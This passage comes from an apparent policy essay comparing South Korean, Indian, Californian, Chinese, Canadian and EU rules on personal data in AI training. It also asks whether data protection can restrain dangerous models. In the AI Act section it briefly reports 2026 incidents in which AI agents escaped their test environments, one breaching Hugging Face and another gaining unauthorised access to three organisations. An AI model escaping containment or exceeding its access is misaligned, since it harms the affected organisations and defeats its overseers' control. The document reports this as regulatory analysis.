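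The company must submit the special assessment, called a "risk factor assessment", before the PIPC decides. The decree will define when a company needs one, taking into account whether the project uses sensitive data or identification numbers and how seriously it could affect people. BKL expects the assessment to cover discrimination, excessive identification and harm to third parties as well as privacy.

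The PIPC may attach conditions to its approval. Under Article 28-15 it also chooses which of the Act's ordinary protections to switch off for the project. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee added wording to make clear that approval does not lift all of them automatically. The delivery company's request might look like this:

| Rules the PIPC can switch off | Would the delivery company need it? |
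|---|---|
| Limits on using data for a new purpose or passing it on (Articles 18 and 19) | Yes, because it filmed the street only to steer |
| Duties to tell people where their data came from and how a company uses it (Articles 20 and 20-2) | Probably, because it cannot contact the pedestrians |
| Restrictions on sensitive data and identification numbers (Articles 23, 24 and 24-2) | Perhaps for sensitive data, if the footage shows people entering a clinic |
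| Restrictions on fixed and mobile cameras (Articles 25 and 25-2) | Perhaps |
| Rules on contractors who process data abroad (Article 28-8) | Only if it trains the model in a foreign data centre |

South Korea's approach is more precise than the exemptions in Japan and the EU, which apply equally to every qualifying project. The list of exemptions, as Shin & Kim give it, does not cover the duty to keep data secure or people's rights to see their data, have it erased or stop its use. A pedestrian could therefore still object in principle, but she is unlikely to know that a robot filmed her.

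The Act requires the company to state the purpose and type of use in its privacy policy. Once the PIPC has decided, it must publish the applicant's name, the main points it reviewed and a summary of any risk assessment. Journalists and campaigners can read these summaries only after the decision, and a company could start training the next day. The law firms mention no stage for public comment on applications. The summaries will also be less informative if companies persuade the PIPC to leave details out. BKL already advises its clients to consider which trade secrets and security details they need to withhold.

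### The fast track

The PIPC plans to convene an expert committee and decide on a new kind of project within 30 days, and on a project that resembles an earlier case within 15 days, according to ZDNet Korea. By comparison, a European regulator has eight weeks to respond when a company consults it about a high-risk project.

There are good reasons for a fast track. A regulator that has spent a month examining one scam detector learns little by repeating the work for the next one. Small companies benefit because they can copy safeguards that the PIPC has already accepted from a larger competitor. A company that improves its model every few months could not sensibly wait for a full review each time.

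One risk is that projects using very different data could count as similar. As BKL describes it, Article 28-12 compares the substance, method or form of the AI technology or service and does not mention the data. Suppose the PIPC approves a speech recogniser that a parcel company trains on customer calls, and a suicide helpline then applies to train the same software on its own recordings. The technology is identical, but a leak from the helpline would do far more harm. Small differences can also add up if each approval can serve as a model for the next. The tenth project may then have little in common with the first, the only one to receive a full review.

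The requirements still apply on the fast track. The PIPC could avoid both problems by comparing the data and the people affected as well as the technology. The Act leaves the procedure to the decree and the PIPC's notices.

### Supervision after approval

Under Article 28-13 the PIPC must periodically check whether companies keep to what it approved, and may demand documents. Article 28-14 then obliges it to halt all processing of personal data under an approval on any of five grounds:

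1. The company obtained the approval by false or improper means.
2. The project does not meet one of the requirements in Article 28-12.
3. The company does not meet a condition that the PIPC imposed.
4. The company has not started processing within six months of the approval and has no good reason for the delay.
5. Circumstances have changed so much that the project clearly cannot achieve its purpose.

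If someone finds a way to train equally good models on pseudonymised footage, the delivery company will no longer need the originals, and on a literal reading of the second ground the PIPC would have to stop the project. That would be sensible, because the exemption would not outlast the reason for it, but the regulator would have to follow the technology closely.

The third ground seems too blunt. A company that files one compliance report late has failed to meet a condition, and the Act provides for halting everything. A regulator whose main sanction is so drastic may avoid finding breaches, or may write conditions so vague that companies can hardly break them.

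The six-month rule stops companies from stockpiling approvals. It also keeps the risk assessment reasonably current, which matters because a year-old description of a model may be useless. A start-up that applies before it has secured funding or computing power could miss the deadline for a good reason. But the rule limits only when a project starts. Neither law firm mentions an end date for approvals, whereas a sandbox permission expires after four years at the latest. A company that improves its model continuously could keep using people's original records indefinitely, unless the PIPC sets an end date as a condition.

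It is also unclear what a halt would mean for a finished model. The company must take the "necessary measures" without delay and report the results. If the PIPC found after training that the company had lied in its application, it could stop further use of the footage. Whether it could also order the company to withdraw or delete the model would probably depend, as in Europe, on whether the model still contains personal data.

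The draft decree fills some of these gaps. The PIPC published it on 23 November 2026 and is taking comments until 4 January 2027, according to Newspim's *개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고* (2026). Companies would have to name a person responsible for the data and destroy the data once they no longer need it, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (2026). However, the company would presumably be the first to judge whether it still needs the data.

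Companies that hold unaltered footage or recordings also have more to lose from a leak. Since 11 September 2026, a separate amendment has allowed the PIPC to fine a company up to 10% of its total turnover for serious and repeated leaks, according to *개보위 "예산·인력·점검 투자 입증시 과징금 최대 40% 감경"* (최, 2026). The regulator also plans to cut the base amount of a fine by up to 40% for companies that can prove they invested in data protection beforehand, unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

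### Who supervises the supervisor?

The most far-reaching criticism concerns the regulator's new role. Min argues in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, written shortly before the final vote, that data protection law normally trusts companies to act within limits that others can enforce, whereas the amendment moves the decision to the regulator. Min asks, "Who supervises the supervisor?" Shin & Kim likewise call the system a "de facto permission regime", but mainly discuss how companies should prepare for it.

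The European and Australian cases make the older model look less attractive than Min suggests, because regulators there first looked at ChatGPT and I-MED's scans in response to news stories. A Korean company that uses the exemption cannot start training until the regulator has considered whether it needs the data.

Min's question is harder to answer once the PIPC has approved a project. If the project then harms people, the authority that would normally investigate is the one that found the risk manifestly low. A regulator may be slow to conclude that it was wrong, particularly if it would then have to shut down the whole project. Published summaries help outsiders notice mistakes, but outsiders will not know why the PIPC accepted a company's safeguards unless it also publishes its reasoning.

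The PIPC has also campaigned for the exemption. The day after the bill passed its first committee in May, the PIPC promised Hyundai's engineers more support, including "a special AI law". In July it announced a support scheme to reduce legal uncertainty for AI developers and presented the exemption alongside it, according to ZDNet Korea's *개보위, AI개발 리스크 해소 '안심 지원 체계' 구축* (2026). Health Data Research UK was in a similar position with Foresight, when it both promoted a research programme and approved its projects. The PIPC has a legal duty to protect people's data, which the British charity's board did not have to the same degree, but it will be under pressure to show that the new route works. How often it refuses applications, as shown on its website, could help readers judge how it responds to that pressure.

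The PIPC replies that the amendment allows wider use of data but adds supervision to match. ZDNet Korea quotes Song as saying that the exemption reasonably expands opportunities to use personal data at a time when progress in AI determines national competitiveness. The comparison with the sandbox supports the PIPC, because the science ministry, which granted the trauma-room permission, exists partly to promote the industry. Companies that use the new route will answer to the PIPC, which has a stronger reason to refuse.

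The PIPC also doubts that the old rules protected people well. When it opened a consultation on wider reform in August, PIPC (2026) argued that Korean law still relies largely on consent, although people do not read long privacy statements and tire of constant requests. It plans to announce its reforms by the end of 2026. The argument about fatigue is fair for an app's customers, who get such requests often, but it does not apply to the pedestrian in the robot's footage, who was never asked for consent.

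People like her have no part in the procedure. Kwon points out that, although each project had a clear public benefit, the patients, pedestrians and callers in the sandbox cases never applied to take part in a trial. He wants companies to test their limits on access, sharing and retention as seriously as they test the technology, and regulators to publish failures and their reasons for halting projects. The amendment requires the PIPC to publish what it reviewed when it decides on an application, but the law firms mention no such duty when it halts a project. The public could therefore learn that the regulator had approved the delivery company's plans but not that it later stopped them.

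## India: personal data that is already public

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves or that a law requires someone to publish. An Indian company, unlike a Korean one, may therefore not need anyone's permission to train on public web text. The Act also exempts research and statistics.

### The two exemptions

Section 3(c)(ii) of the Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) excludes public personal data from the law. It gives the example of a woman who makes her personal data public by blogging her views on social media. Unlike in Europe, no data protection duty then applies to her posts, even if they concern her health or religion.

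The exclusion matters so much because the Act offers scrapers few alternatives. It has no legitimate-interest ground, and the "legitimate uses" that need no consent cover matters such as medical emergencies, employment and state benefits. Before asking for consent, a company must send each person a notice itemising the data, which a scraper cannot do for millions of strangers.

The other exemption, in section 17(2)(b), covers processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics. The company must not use the data to take a decision specific to the person, and it must follow standards set by the government. The IT ministry, MeitY, published them in November 2025. Under MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), anyone who relies on the exemption must:

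- process the data lawfully, and only for research, archiving or statistics
- use no more data than the purpose needs, and keep it no longer than necessary
- make reasonable efforts to keep it complete, accurate and consistent
- protect it with reasonable security measures
- accept responsibility for meeting these standards

The same list includes a duty to inform people, but only when the state uses their data to provide benefits or services. Researchers do not need to get ethics approval, publish anything about the project or show a public interest. Neither the Act nor the Rules define "research", so the term is even more open than in Britain.

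A developer could try to rely on the research exemption for scraped data that does not count as public, because training a chatbot is not in itself a decision about anyone. A lender might even argue that it can train a credit model on past borrowers' records, since the model will decide only about new applicants. The Act does not clearly rule this out. A developer that failed one of the standards would lose the exemption and need consent, which is in theory a heavy sanction.

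### When the duties begin

The government is phasing the Act in. According to the official notification, reproduced in DPDP Wiki's *Commencement of provisions of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2025), the definitions and the sections that set up the regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect in November 2025. Most of the rest, including the consent requirement, both exemptions and nearly all the Board's powers, starts on 13 May 2027. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of DPDP Act and Notification of DPDP Rules* (2025) gives 14 May. The dates probably differ because the notification is dated 13 November 2025, but the government says it issued it on the 14th.

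A developer that scrapes the web before May 2027 breaks no duty under the Act. But storage counts as processing, so a developer that still holds the dataset then will need consent or one of the exemptions. The Act lets companies keep using data they collected earlier with consent, but has no such rule for scraped data.

The Board may not be ready either. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, and by 14 November it had not completed the appointments, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

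### One sentence from four sources

Suppose a scraper collects the sentence "Anil Rao of Pune had tuberculosis in March." Whether the Act protects this invented patient depends on how the sentence got onto the web:

| Where the scraper found it | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Anil's own public blog | No, because he published it himself |
| A friend's post asking neighbours to help him | Yes, unless Anil got the friend to post it |
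| A stolen hospital file that someone put on a forum | Yes |
| A court judgment on his insurance claim | No, if Indian law obliged the court to publish that detail |

The blog is the easiest case, but even there the Act leaves gaps. It does not define "publicly available", so it is unclear whether a post that only 500 followers can see qualifies. It also does not specify what happens if Anil deletes the post after a scraper has copied it. While the exclusion applies, he has no right under the Act to object or to have the copy erased.

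Indian law is stricter than European law on the friend's post. An Indian developer needs Anil's consent unless the research exemption covers its work. It cannot rely on the intrusion being slight, as Meta could in Cologne. The friend may post freely because the Act exempts individuals acting for personal purposes, but that exemption does not cover a company that copies the post.

The law on a stolen hospital file is clear, but the file is hard to recognise as stolen because somebody may have pasted it into a forum without mentioning the theft. Indian computer law punishes unauthorised access, but according to the IAPP's *Scraping public data in India*, by the lawyer Ayush Sahay, it does not address the scraping of openly visible sites. A scraper who copies the file from a forum has not broken into the hospital and may not know that anyone did.

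A court judgment qualifies for this part of the exclusion only if a law in force in India requires its publication. An Indian company that scrapes American court records therefore cannot use it, although the Act covers the company's processing. Even Indian records quickly become hard to trace to their original publication. The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, pointed out in August 2025 that such data may resurface elsewhere long after its legal publication, according to The Week's *Ambiguities in DPDP Act to publicly available data pose practical challenges* (2025).

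The words are identical in all four cases, so no filter that reads only the text can separate them. The web address helps a little because it can identify a court's website, but it cannot show whether a blogger is writing about himself or where a forum user got a file. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation but makes the cases harder to separate, because it leaves one copy of a sentence that may have had several sources.

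It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers the information itself or only copies taken from the public source. The Act refers to data that the person has made public, which suggests that Anil's blog post would exclude every copy, including the one in the stolen file. If only copies from the public source are excluded, a developer would have to trace the origin of each copy it holds.

Suppose a company scrapes ten million posts, and a million of them mention someone other than the author. If its software recognises 90% of that million, 100,000 remain in the training set, and the company cannot tell which of the people mentioned in them asked for the post. IAMAI called such checks "practically unfeasible", according to Nagar's *IAMAI raises concerns over DPDP Act clause impacting AI model training* (2025). The policy experts cited in Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout still leaves AI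 training and bias in a legal* (2025) also consider the test extremely difficult to apply to large mixed datasets.

### Who would notice a mistake

The developer decides for itself which data is public. India Briefing, a business guide, advises companies to record their sources and their reasons for relying on the exclusion. This is sensible, but the Act does not require it. A company that relies on consent must be able to prove that it obtained consent, but section 3, which contains the exclusion, does not mention proof.

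The Board can open an inquiry only after a complaint, a company's report of a data breach, a referral from the government or a court's direction. Italy's regulator, by contrast, acted on its own initiative after reading about the ChatGPT bug. Before complaining to the Board, Anil must take his grievance to the company, but he may have no way of knowing that it holds his data, because his right of access applies only to companies to which he has given consent, not to those that took his data without asking. If the Board considers his complaint frivolous, it can make him pay costs.

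Only companies that the government designates as "significant" must carry out an impact assessment each year and have the main findings sent to the Board. These assessments do not cover data that a company treats as public. The maximum fine for most breaches, which would include using data without consent, is 500 million rupees, according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025).

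### Public data in California, China and Canada

The California Consumer Privacy Act also excludes "publicly available" information. Information qualifies if it lawfully comes from government records, or if the company has a reasonable basis to believe that the person it describes or widely distributed media lawfully made it public. It also qualifies if the person told someone who then published it, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. Anil's friend's post could therefore be exempt in California. The stolen file would not be lawfully public, though a company that reasonably misjudged its origin would have a defence. The exclusion does not cover biometric data that a company collects about people without their knowledge. The Californian test is easier for developers to apply than India's, but it protects people less when someone else writes about them.

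China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers public data. A company may use information without consent if the person disclosed it or someone else lawfully did, but only "within a reasonable scope". The person can refuse, and the company needs consent if the use would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests. A developer could probably train a general language model on Anil's blog post, but would have to stop using it if he refused, and would need his consent to build a tool that scores his health risks. The company makes the first judgment about what is reasonable, but unlike in India, the law continues to apply, so a regulator can later disagree.

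Canadian regulators hold that personal data stays protected when people post it publicly. The federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings on OpenAI on 6 May 2026, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002* (2026). They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly on public internet sources. They accepted that building language models is an appropriate purpose but found that OpenAI had no valid consent for scraping, according to MLT Aikins' *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI's ChatGPT*. They also found the collection too broad because it could include people's health conditions, their political views and information about children, according to FIPA's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe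 finds*. OpenAI has since retired the earlier models and now masks details such as names and phone numbers in public training data, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. The investigation began in 2023, and its findings came too late to affect how those models were trained, but the masking applies to new ones.

### What ministers say the Act means

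In February 2025 a member of India's upper house asked how the government prevented the misuse of public user data for AI training. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for IT, answered that the Act requires organisations that scrape such data to obtain consent and respect individual rights (MeitY's *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (2025)). He had given a similar answer in August 2024. Neither answer fits the Act's example of the blogger.

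A minister's answer cannot change a statute, and a court would probably start from the text. Lawyers disagree about how much scraping the text exempts. The International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* concludes that datasets scraped from public pages and profiles fall outside the Act. Shaharbanu and Sharma, in *Publicly available personal data exemption is unclear*, warn that the apparent exemption for scrapers may not hold. The four cases above support the warning, since a typical scrape contains data from all four.

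The Home Ministry told a parliamentary panel that security agencies gather only public information when they scrape social media, and that "privacy is never violated", according to The Federal's *Web scraping of public data does not violate privacy, says Home Ministry*. In the same submission, the ministry said agencies use AI to match individuals across several data sources. Linking scattered posts about one person can reveal things that no single post does, so it could violate privacy even if every post was public.

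The government's general case for its approach is economic. The Press Information Bureau calls the new system "practical and innovation-friendly", and the foreword to the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) complains that a few global players hold most of the computing power, data and models. The Guidelines do not settle the training question. According to the law firm JSA (2025), they leave it to the Act's implementation, but the Rules published the same month as the Guidelines do not mention it.

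### Critics on both sides

Industry wants a wider exemption. IAMAI asked MeitY to amend the Act and, until then, to exempt companies that process personal data solely to train or fine-tune AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *Allow Publicly Available Personal Data For AI Use*. It argued that the current rule would hurt start-ups most and that India must keep pace with the United States and China. In *IAMAI Bats For DPDP Act's Exemption For AI Training* (Bansal, 2025), the journalist Aakriti Bansal objected that framing the issue as national competitiveness avoids deeper questions. The comparison with China is weak, since Chinese law lets people refuse such processing and IAMAI's interim exemption would not. IAMAI's argument about start-ups is stronger, because a large company can afford to license data or trace its sources and a start-up often cannot.

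Privacy critics want the existing exclusion narrowed or struck down. Law School Policy Review (2026) argues that the law regulates least where AI developers can most easily collect and reuse personal data. NALSAR Tech Law Forum, a law school blog, calls the exclusion a "radical outlier" and argues that it fails the test in *Puttaswamy*, the judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. California also excludes public data, so "outlier" is too strong. The constitutional argument is more serious, because the exclusion removes every protection regardless of later use.

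Sahay proposes a compromise in which the law would define "public", developers would disclose the categories of data they train on, and start-ups and researchers would get temporary relief if they met basic conditions on security and purpose. This would give outsiders something to check, but Anil could not tell from a list of categories whether the dataset included information about his illness.

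The government could grant such relief, or IAMAI's broader version, without returning to Parliament. Section 17(5) lets it exempt any company or class of companies from any provision of the Act. This power lasts for five years after the section takes effect, until about May 2032. The Supreme Court is now reviewing provisions that include this power and the research exemption, according to *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* (Anandan, 2026).

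## Whether data protection can restrain dangerous AI models

An Indian developer that trains only on public text may owe no data protection duties to anyone. The people who wrote the text lose their rights over it. The rest of the public may also lose protection, if those duties could have restrained a dangerous model. A dangerous model here means one that can help people break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, or one that acts outside its developer's control.

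Data protection law might restrain dangerous AI models in four ways. A regulator could stop the training or keep the model off the market. Impact assessments and records could show outsiders what a developer is building. Restrictions on data could limit what a model learns, and the threat of a deletion order could make developers more careful.

### What regulators have changed so far

Regulators have stopped AI services or training several times, and have mostly gained delay and better notices. An order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, closed ChatGPT there for four weeks, and OpenAI did not have to change the model to restore the service. Meta delayed training on Europeans' posts for eleven months but kept releasing new Llama models. A four-week stop could be valuable if someone used it to find out whether a model was dangerous, but the Garante spent the time on notices,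 objections and age checks because those are what the law makes it responsible for.

Regulators have learned more about training data than about what models can do. Italy's Garante learned which sources OpenAI had used and what it had filtered out, but little about the model's abilities can be inferred from that. France's CNIL only recommends that developers name the riskiest capabilities they can foresee. South Korea's regulator will examine projects before training, and its assessment may cover harm to third parties, though the companies applying will mostly be reusing footage or customer records.

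*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how the law should treat models' false statements, criticises the impact assessment as "individualistic in orientation" because it measures effects on particular people and misses wider ones, such as changes in what a society takes to be true. This criticism is a little too strong for physical dangers, because the GDPR requires the assessment to cover risks to people's rights and freedoms, including the risk of being killed by an engineered virus. But the risk has to come from the use of personal data, and a regulator would struggle to show that a forum member's posts on an unrelated subject had contributed to a virus.

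Data minimisation might limit a model's abilities directly, since models learn from data, but the effect of using less text is small. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the part of a language model's prediction error that depends on the amount of training text, D, shrinks in proportion to D^−0.28. If a regulator made a developer discard a tenth of its text at random, that part of the error would grow by about 3%, and discarding half would increase it by about 21%. For the largest datasets, this part is already a small share of the total error. Regulators have asked for much less. They want developers to filter out phone numbers, health details and sites that refuse scraping.

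Only an order to delete a model removes its capabilities. The FTC has issued such orders only against narrow products, and in Europe the proportionality principle protects expensive general-purpose models from them. The threat of deletion may still change developers' behaviour, but those who fear it will buy licences or filter their training data more carefully, which leaves them with a cleaner dataset and an equally capable model.

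### The sceptical case

A model learns to find software flaws from source code, security manuals, published reports of past flaws, and practice on problems that a computer can mark automatically. It learns biology from textbooks and journal articles. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 virology papers. The GDPR applies because the papers name their authors and some describe patients. If the developer deletes every name, address and case history before training, it meets most of the law's demands, and the model still learns as much about viruses as it would have from the full papers.

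Data protection law applies to nearly every large training project but gives regulators little control over the resulting model. A developer can usually fix a breach by changing the data, the privacy notice or the legal basis, and a regulator would then need another legal ground to keep a ban in place. Authorities may use their powers only for the purpose for which the law granted them, so a court would probably overturn a privacy order whose real aim was to stop a model with dangerous cyber skills.

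Privacy regulators seldom check whether AI models have dangerous skills. The European Data Protection Board expects developers to test whether a model leaks its training data, but testing whether it can break into a company network requires a simulated network, security specialists and access to the model without its safeguards.

Regulation aimed at dangerous abilities avoids these problems. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, defined the models to be regulated as those that might have capabilities sufficient to cause severe harm, so that the rules would match their purpose. The paper acknowledged that somebody must then estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply. Data protection law avoids this difficulty because its application depends only on whether there is personal data. For the same reason, it can be stricter with a gardening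 chatbot trained on members' posts than with a far more capable model trained on code.

Data protection can even hinder safety work. To catch people using its chatbot to plan attacks, a company has to read or scan their conversations and keep some of them, but the minimisation principle pushes it to keep less. Testing a model for discrimination often requires data on ethnicity or health, whose use the GDPR normally forbids. EU legislators had to create an exception for high-risk systems, and in July 2026 they extended it to other AI systems and models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a developer must show that using such data is strictly necessary and consider synthetic or non-sensitive data first.

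### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models in two tiers. Article 53 of the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the duties of every provider. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to regulators on request. They must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform those companies, unless the model falls into the upper tier.

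The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 adds four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm.
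2. Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model.
3. Record serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes risks that include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. According to *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025), an earlier draft of the code of practice, the detailed guidance for providers, also listed automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. Personal data matters for some of these risks but is incidental to most.

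The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice". *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, slightly lower than the GDPR's.

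Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for the most advanced models. The office is still small for the job. Before its powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The office and its outside evaluators also struggled for months to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web.

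The 2026 amendments left these duties and powers in place. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. They also gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and banned sexual deepfake tools.

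### Two exclusions, and a test of them

The Act has two gaps that matter for dangerous models. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of any model before its release or first use, apart from testing in real-world conditions.

Events in 2026 have put both exclusions in dispute. During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments. OpenAI's agent breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament,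 complained of one breach that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web). The Garante had learned of the ChatGPT bug in a similar way.

Bloomberg's sources say the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers doubt it because both incidents happened during tests.

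Whether the AI Act's research exclusion applies may depend on which model was being tested. Article 2(8) covers only work done before a model's release, so a company would have a weak claim to the exclusion when testing a model it already sells in Europe, and a much stronger one when testing an unreleased model. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so an agent's escape onto the internet probably does not qualify as such testing.

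Companies could also lose the exclusion by using an unreleased model internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a provider triggers the Act when it deploys a system inside its own organisation, and that Article 2(6) arguably covers only models used solely for research. An agent that writes a laboratory's production code would then fall under the Act before any customer used it. But the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use "in the Union", so a provider whose model is used only by staff in California can argue that it has not yet met that definition.

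### Why some still want data protection in the picture

The best argument for relying on data protection law is that it applies earlier than the AI Act. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts developers before a launch but still requires them to follow other EU law, and Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR in force. The GDPR applies as soon as a developer starts collecting personal data. A data protection regulator could therefore ask about a model, or freeze the data used to train it, while the AI Office was still arguing over whether it had any authority.

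Data protection law works best against companies that already operate in Europe. Meta had to explain its plans to Ireland's regulator before training began. A foreign start-up with no European users is much harder to reach, and even Italy's Garante argued only that the GDPR had applied to ChatGPT from its launch, by which time OpenAI had finished the training.

Data protection authorities also had their powers years before the AI Act became law. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, the Act was still a bill, and the only regulator to shut the service down in any EU country was a privacy regulator. Data protection authorities have experienced investigators and the right to enter premises. A new danger could again appear before legislators have a rule for it, although these authorities could act only on a privacy breach.

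*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that analysing AI purely in terms of models is outdated, because the size and quality of the dataset largely determine what a model can do. Regulators who look only at the biggest models can miss a smaller one trained on well-chosen data. On this view, governments should look at datasets, and data protection law already requires companies to keep records of theirs.

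Experiments support the premise that restricting training data can limit a model's dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities, and learned little of the dangerous material even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, so the method does less for a model that can search the web.

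That filter looked for virology, however, whereas a privacy filter would look for names. The experiment shows that a regulator with power over training data could make a model less dangerous, but only if it could object to data that isn't about any person, which data protection law doesn't allow. A developer's existing records of its sources could at least help another authority check for dangerous material, if the law let regulators share them. Machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model without retraining it from scratch, could also serve both a patient's request for erasure and the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks.

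The GDPR and the AI Act can also both fail to restrain the same project. A company that calls its training "research" can loosen some of its GDPR duties, and its first argument against duties under the AI Act would be the same label. The tests are different, so a court could accept the claim under one law and reject it under the other. But a project that qualified as research under both would have fewer duties to individuals and none to the AI Office, and the public would mostly have to rely on the data protection authority's remaining powers.

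### The American probe

The United States has neither of these laws at the federal level. Congress had not passed any bill on the most advanced AI models by early December 2026, so the FTC is using its general consumer protection powers to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026) reported the investigation on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

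The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A company deceives consumers if, for instance, it promises safeguards that it does not have. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither category fits an escaped agent well, since the victims were organisations that may never have bought anything from the company whose agent attacked them.

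The FTC probe resembles Italy's action against OpenAI. In both cases, an agency with a general mandate investigated after something had gone wrong, because nobody had a more specific law to use. The FTC could obtain a settlement with real consequences, including the deletion orders it has used before. But it cannot require a company to test for biological risks before release, and a company could reduce its risk of a deception claim by promising less.

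### Where personal data is the main ingredient

Data protection has far more influence over systems that identify, imitate or target particular people. It does not control all of them equally, because the personal data can enter at different points:

| Harm | What personal data contributes | What data protection can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying strangers by their faces | A collection of named photos for the system to search | The collection, and with it the ability to name those people |
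| Cloning a voice | Many speakers' recordings for the general skill, then a short sample of the victim | Recordings collected unlawfully, but rarely the sample a fraudster supplies |
| Sexual deepfakes | Many images of people for the general skill, then a photo of the victim | Images collected unlawfully, but rarely the photo a user uploads |
| Tailored manipulation | A profile of the target's fears, habits and beliefs | The profile, but not the skill of writing persuasively |

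Surveillance is the clearest case of data protection restraining a dangerous model. A face recognition system uses a network that turns photos of the same person into similar lists of numbers, and it identifies people by comparing these lists with a gallery of named faces. If a regulator has the gallery deleted, the system can no longer name anyone in it. Everalbum had to delete its models as well. Such an order removes a harmful ability, but no privacy regulator has yet done this to a general-purpose model.

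Voice cloning and deepfakes are harder to stop through data protection law because the user supplies the victim's data. A developer could obtain consent from every speaker in its training set and still build a tool that copies a stranger's voice from a short recording. The stranger has rights against the person who made the copy, but she can enforce them only if she can find that person.

According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can generate sexual imagery of children, though the images may then appear in any country the model reaches. Removing known abuse images from the training data may not be enough, because a model that has learned what children look like and what pornography looks like may be able to combine the two. Ordinary family photos could therefore contribute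 to this ability, so parents who post them have a direct interest in whether a developer may use them.

A privacy remedy may do little to restrain a dangerous AI model, as the case of X's chatbot Grok shows. In 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator got some Europeans' posts removed from Grok's training, but this did not deal with what Grok could produce. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation of X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

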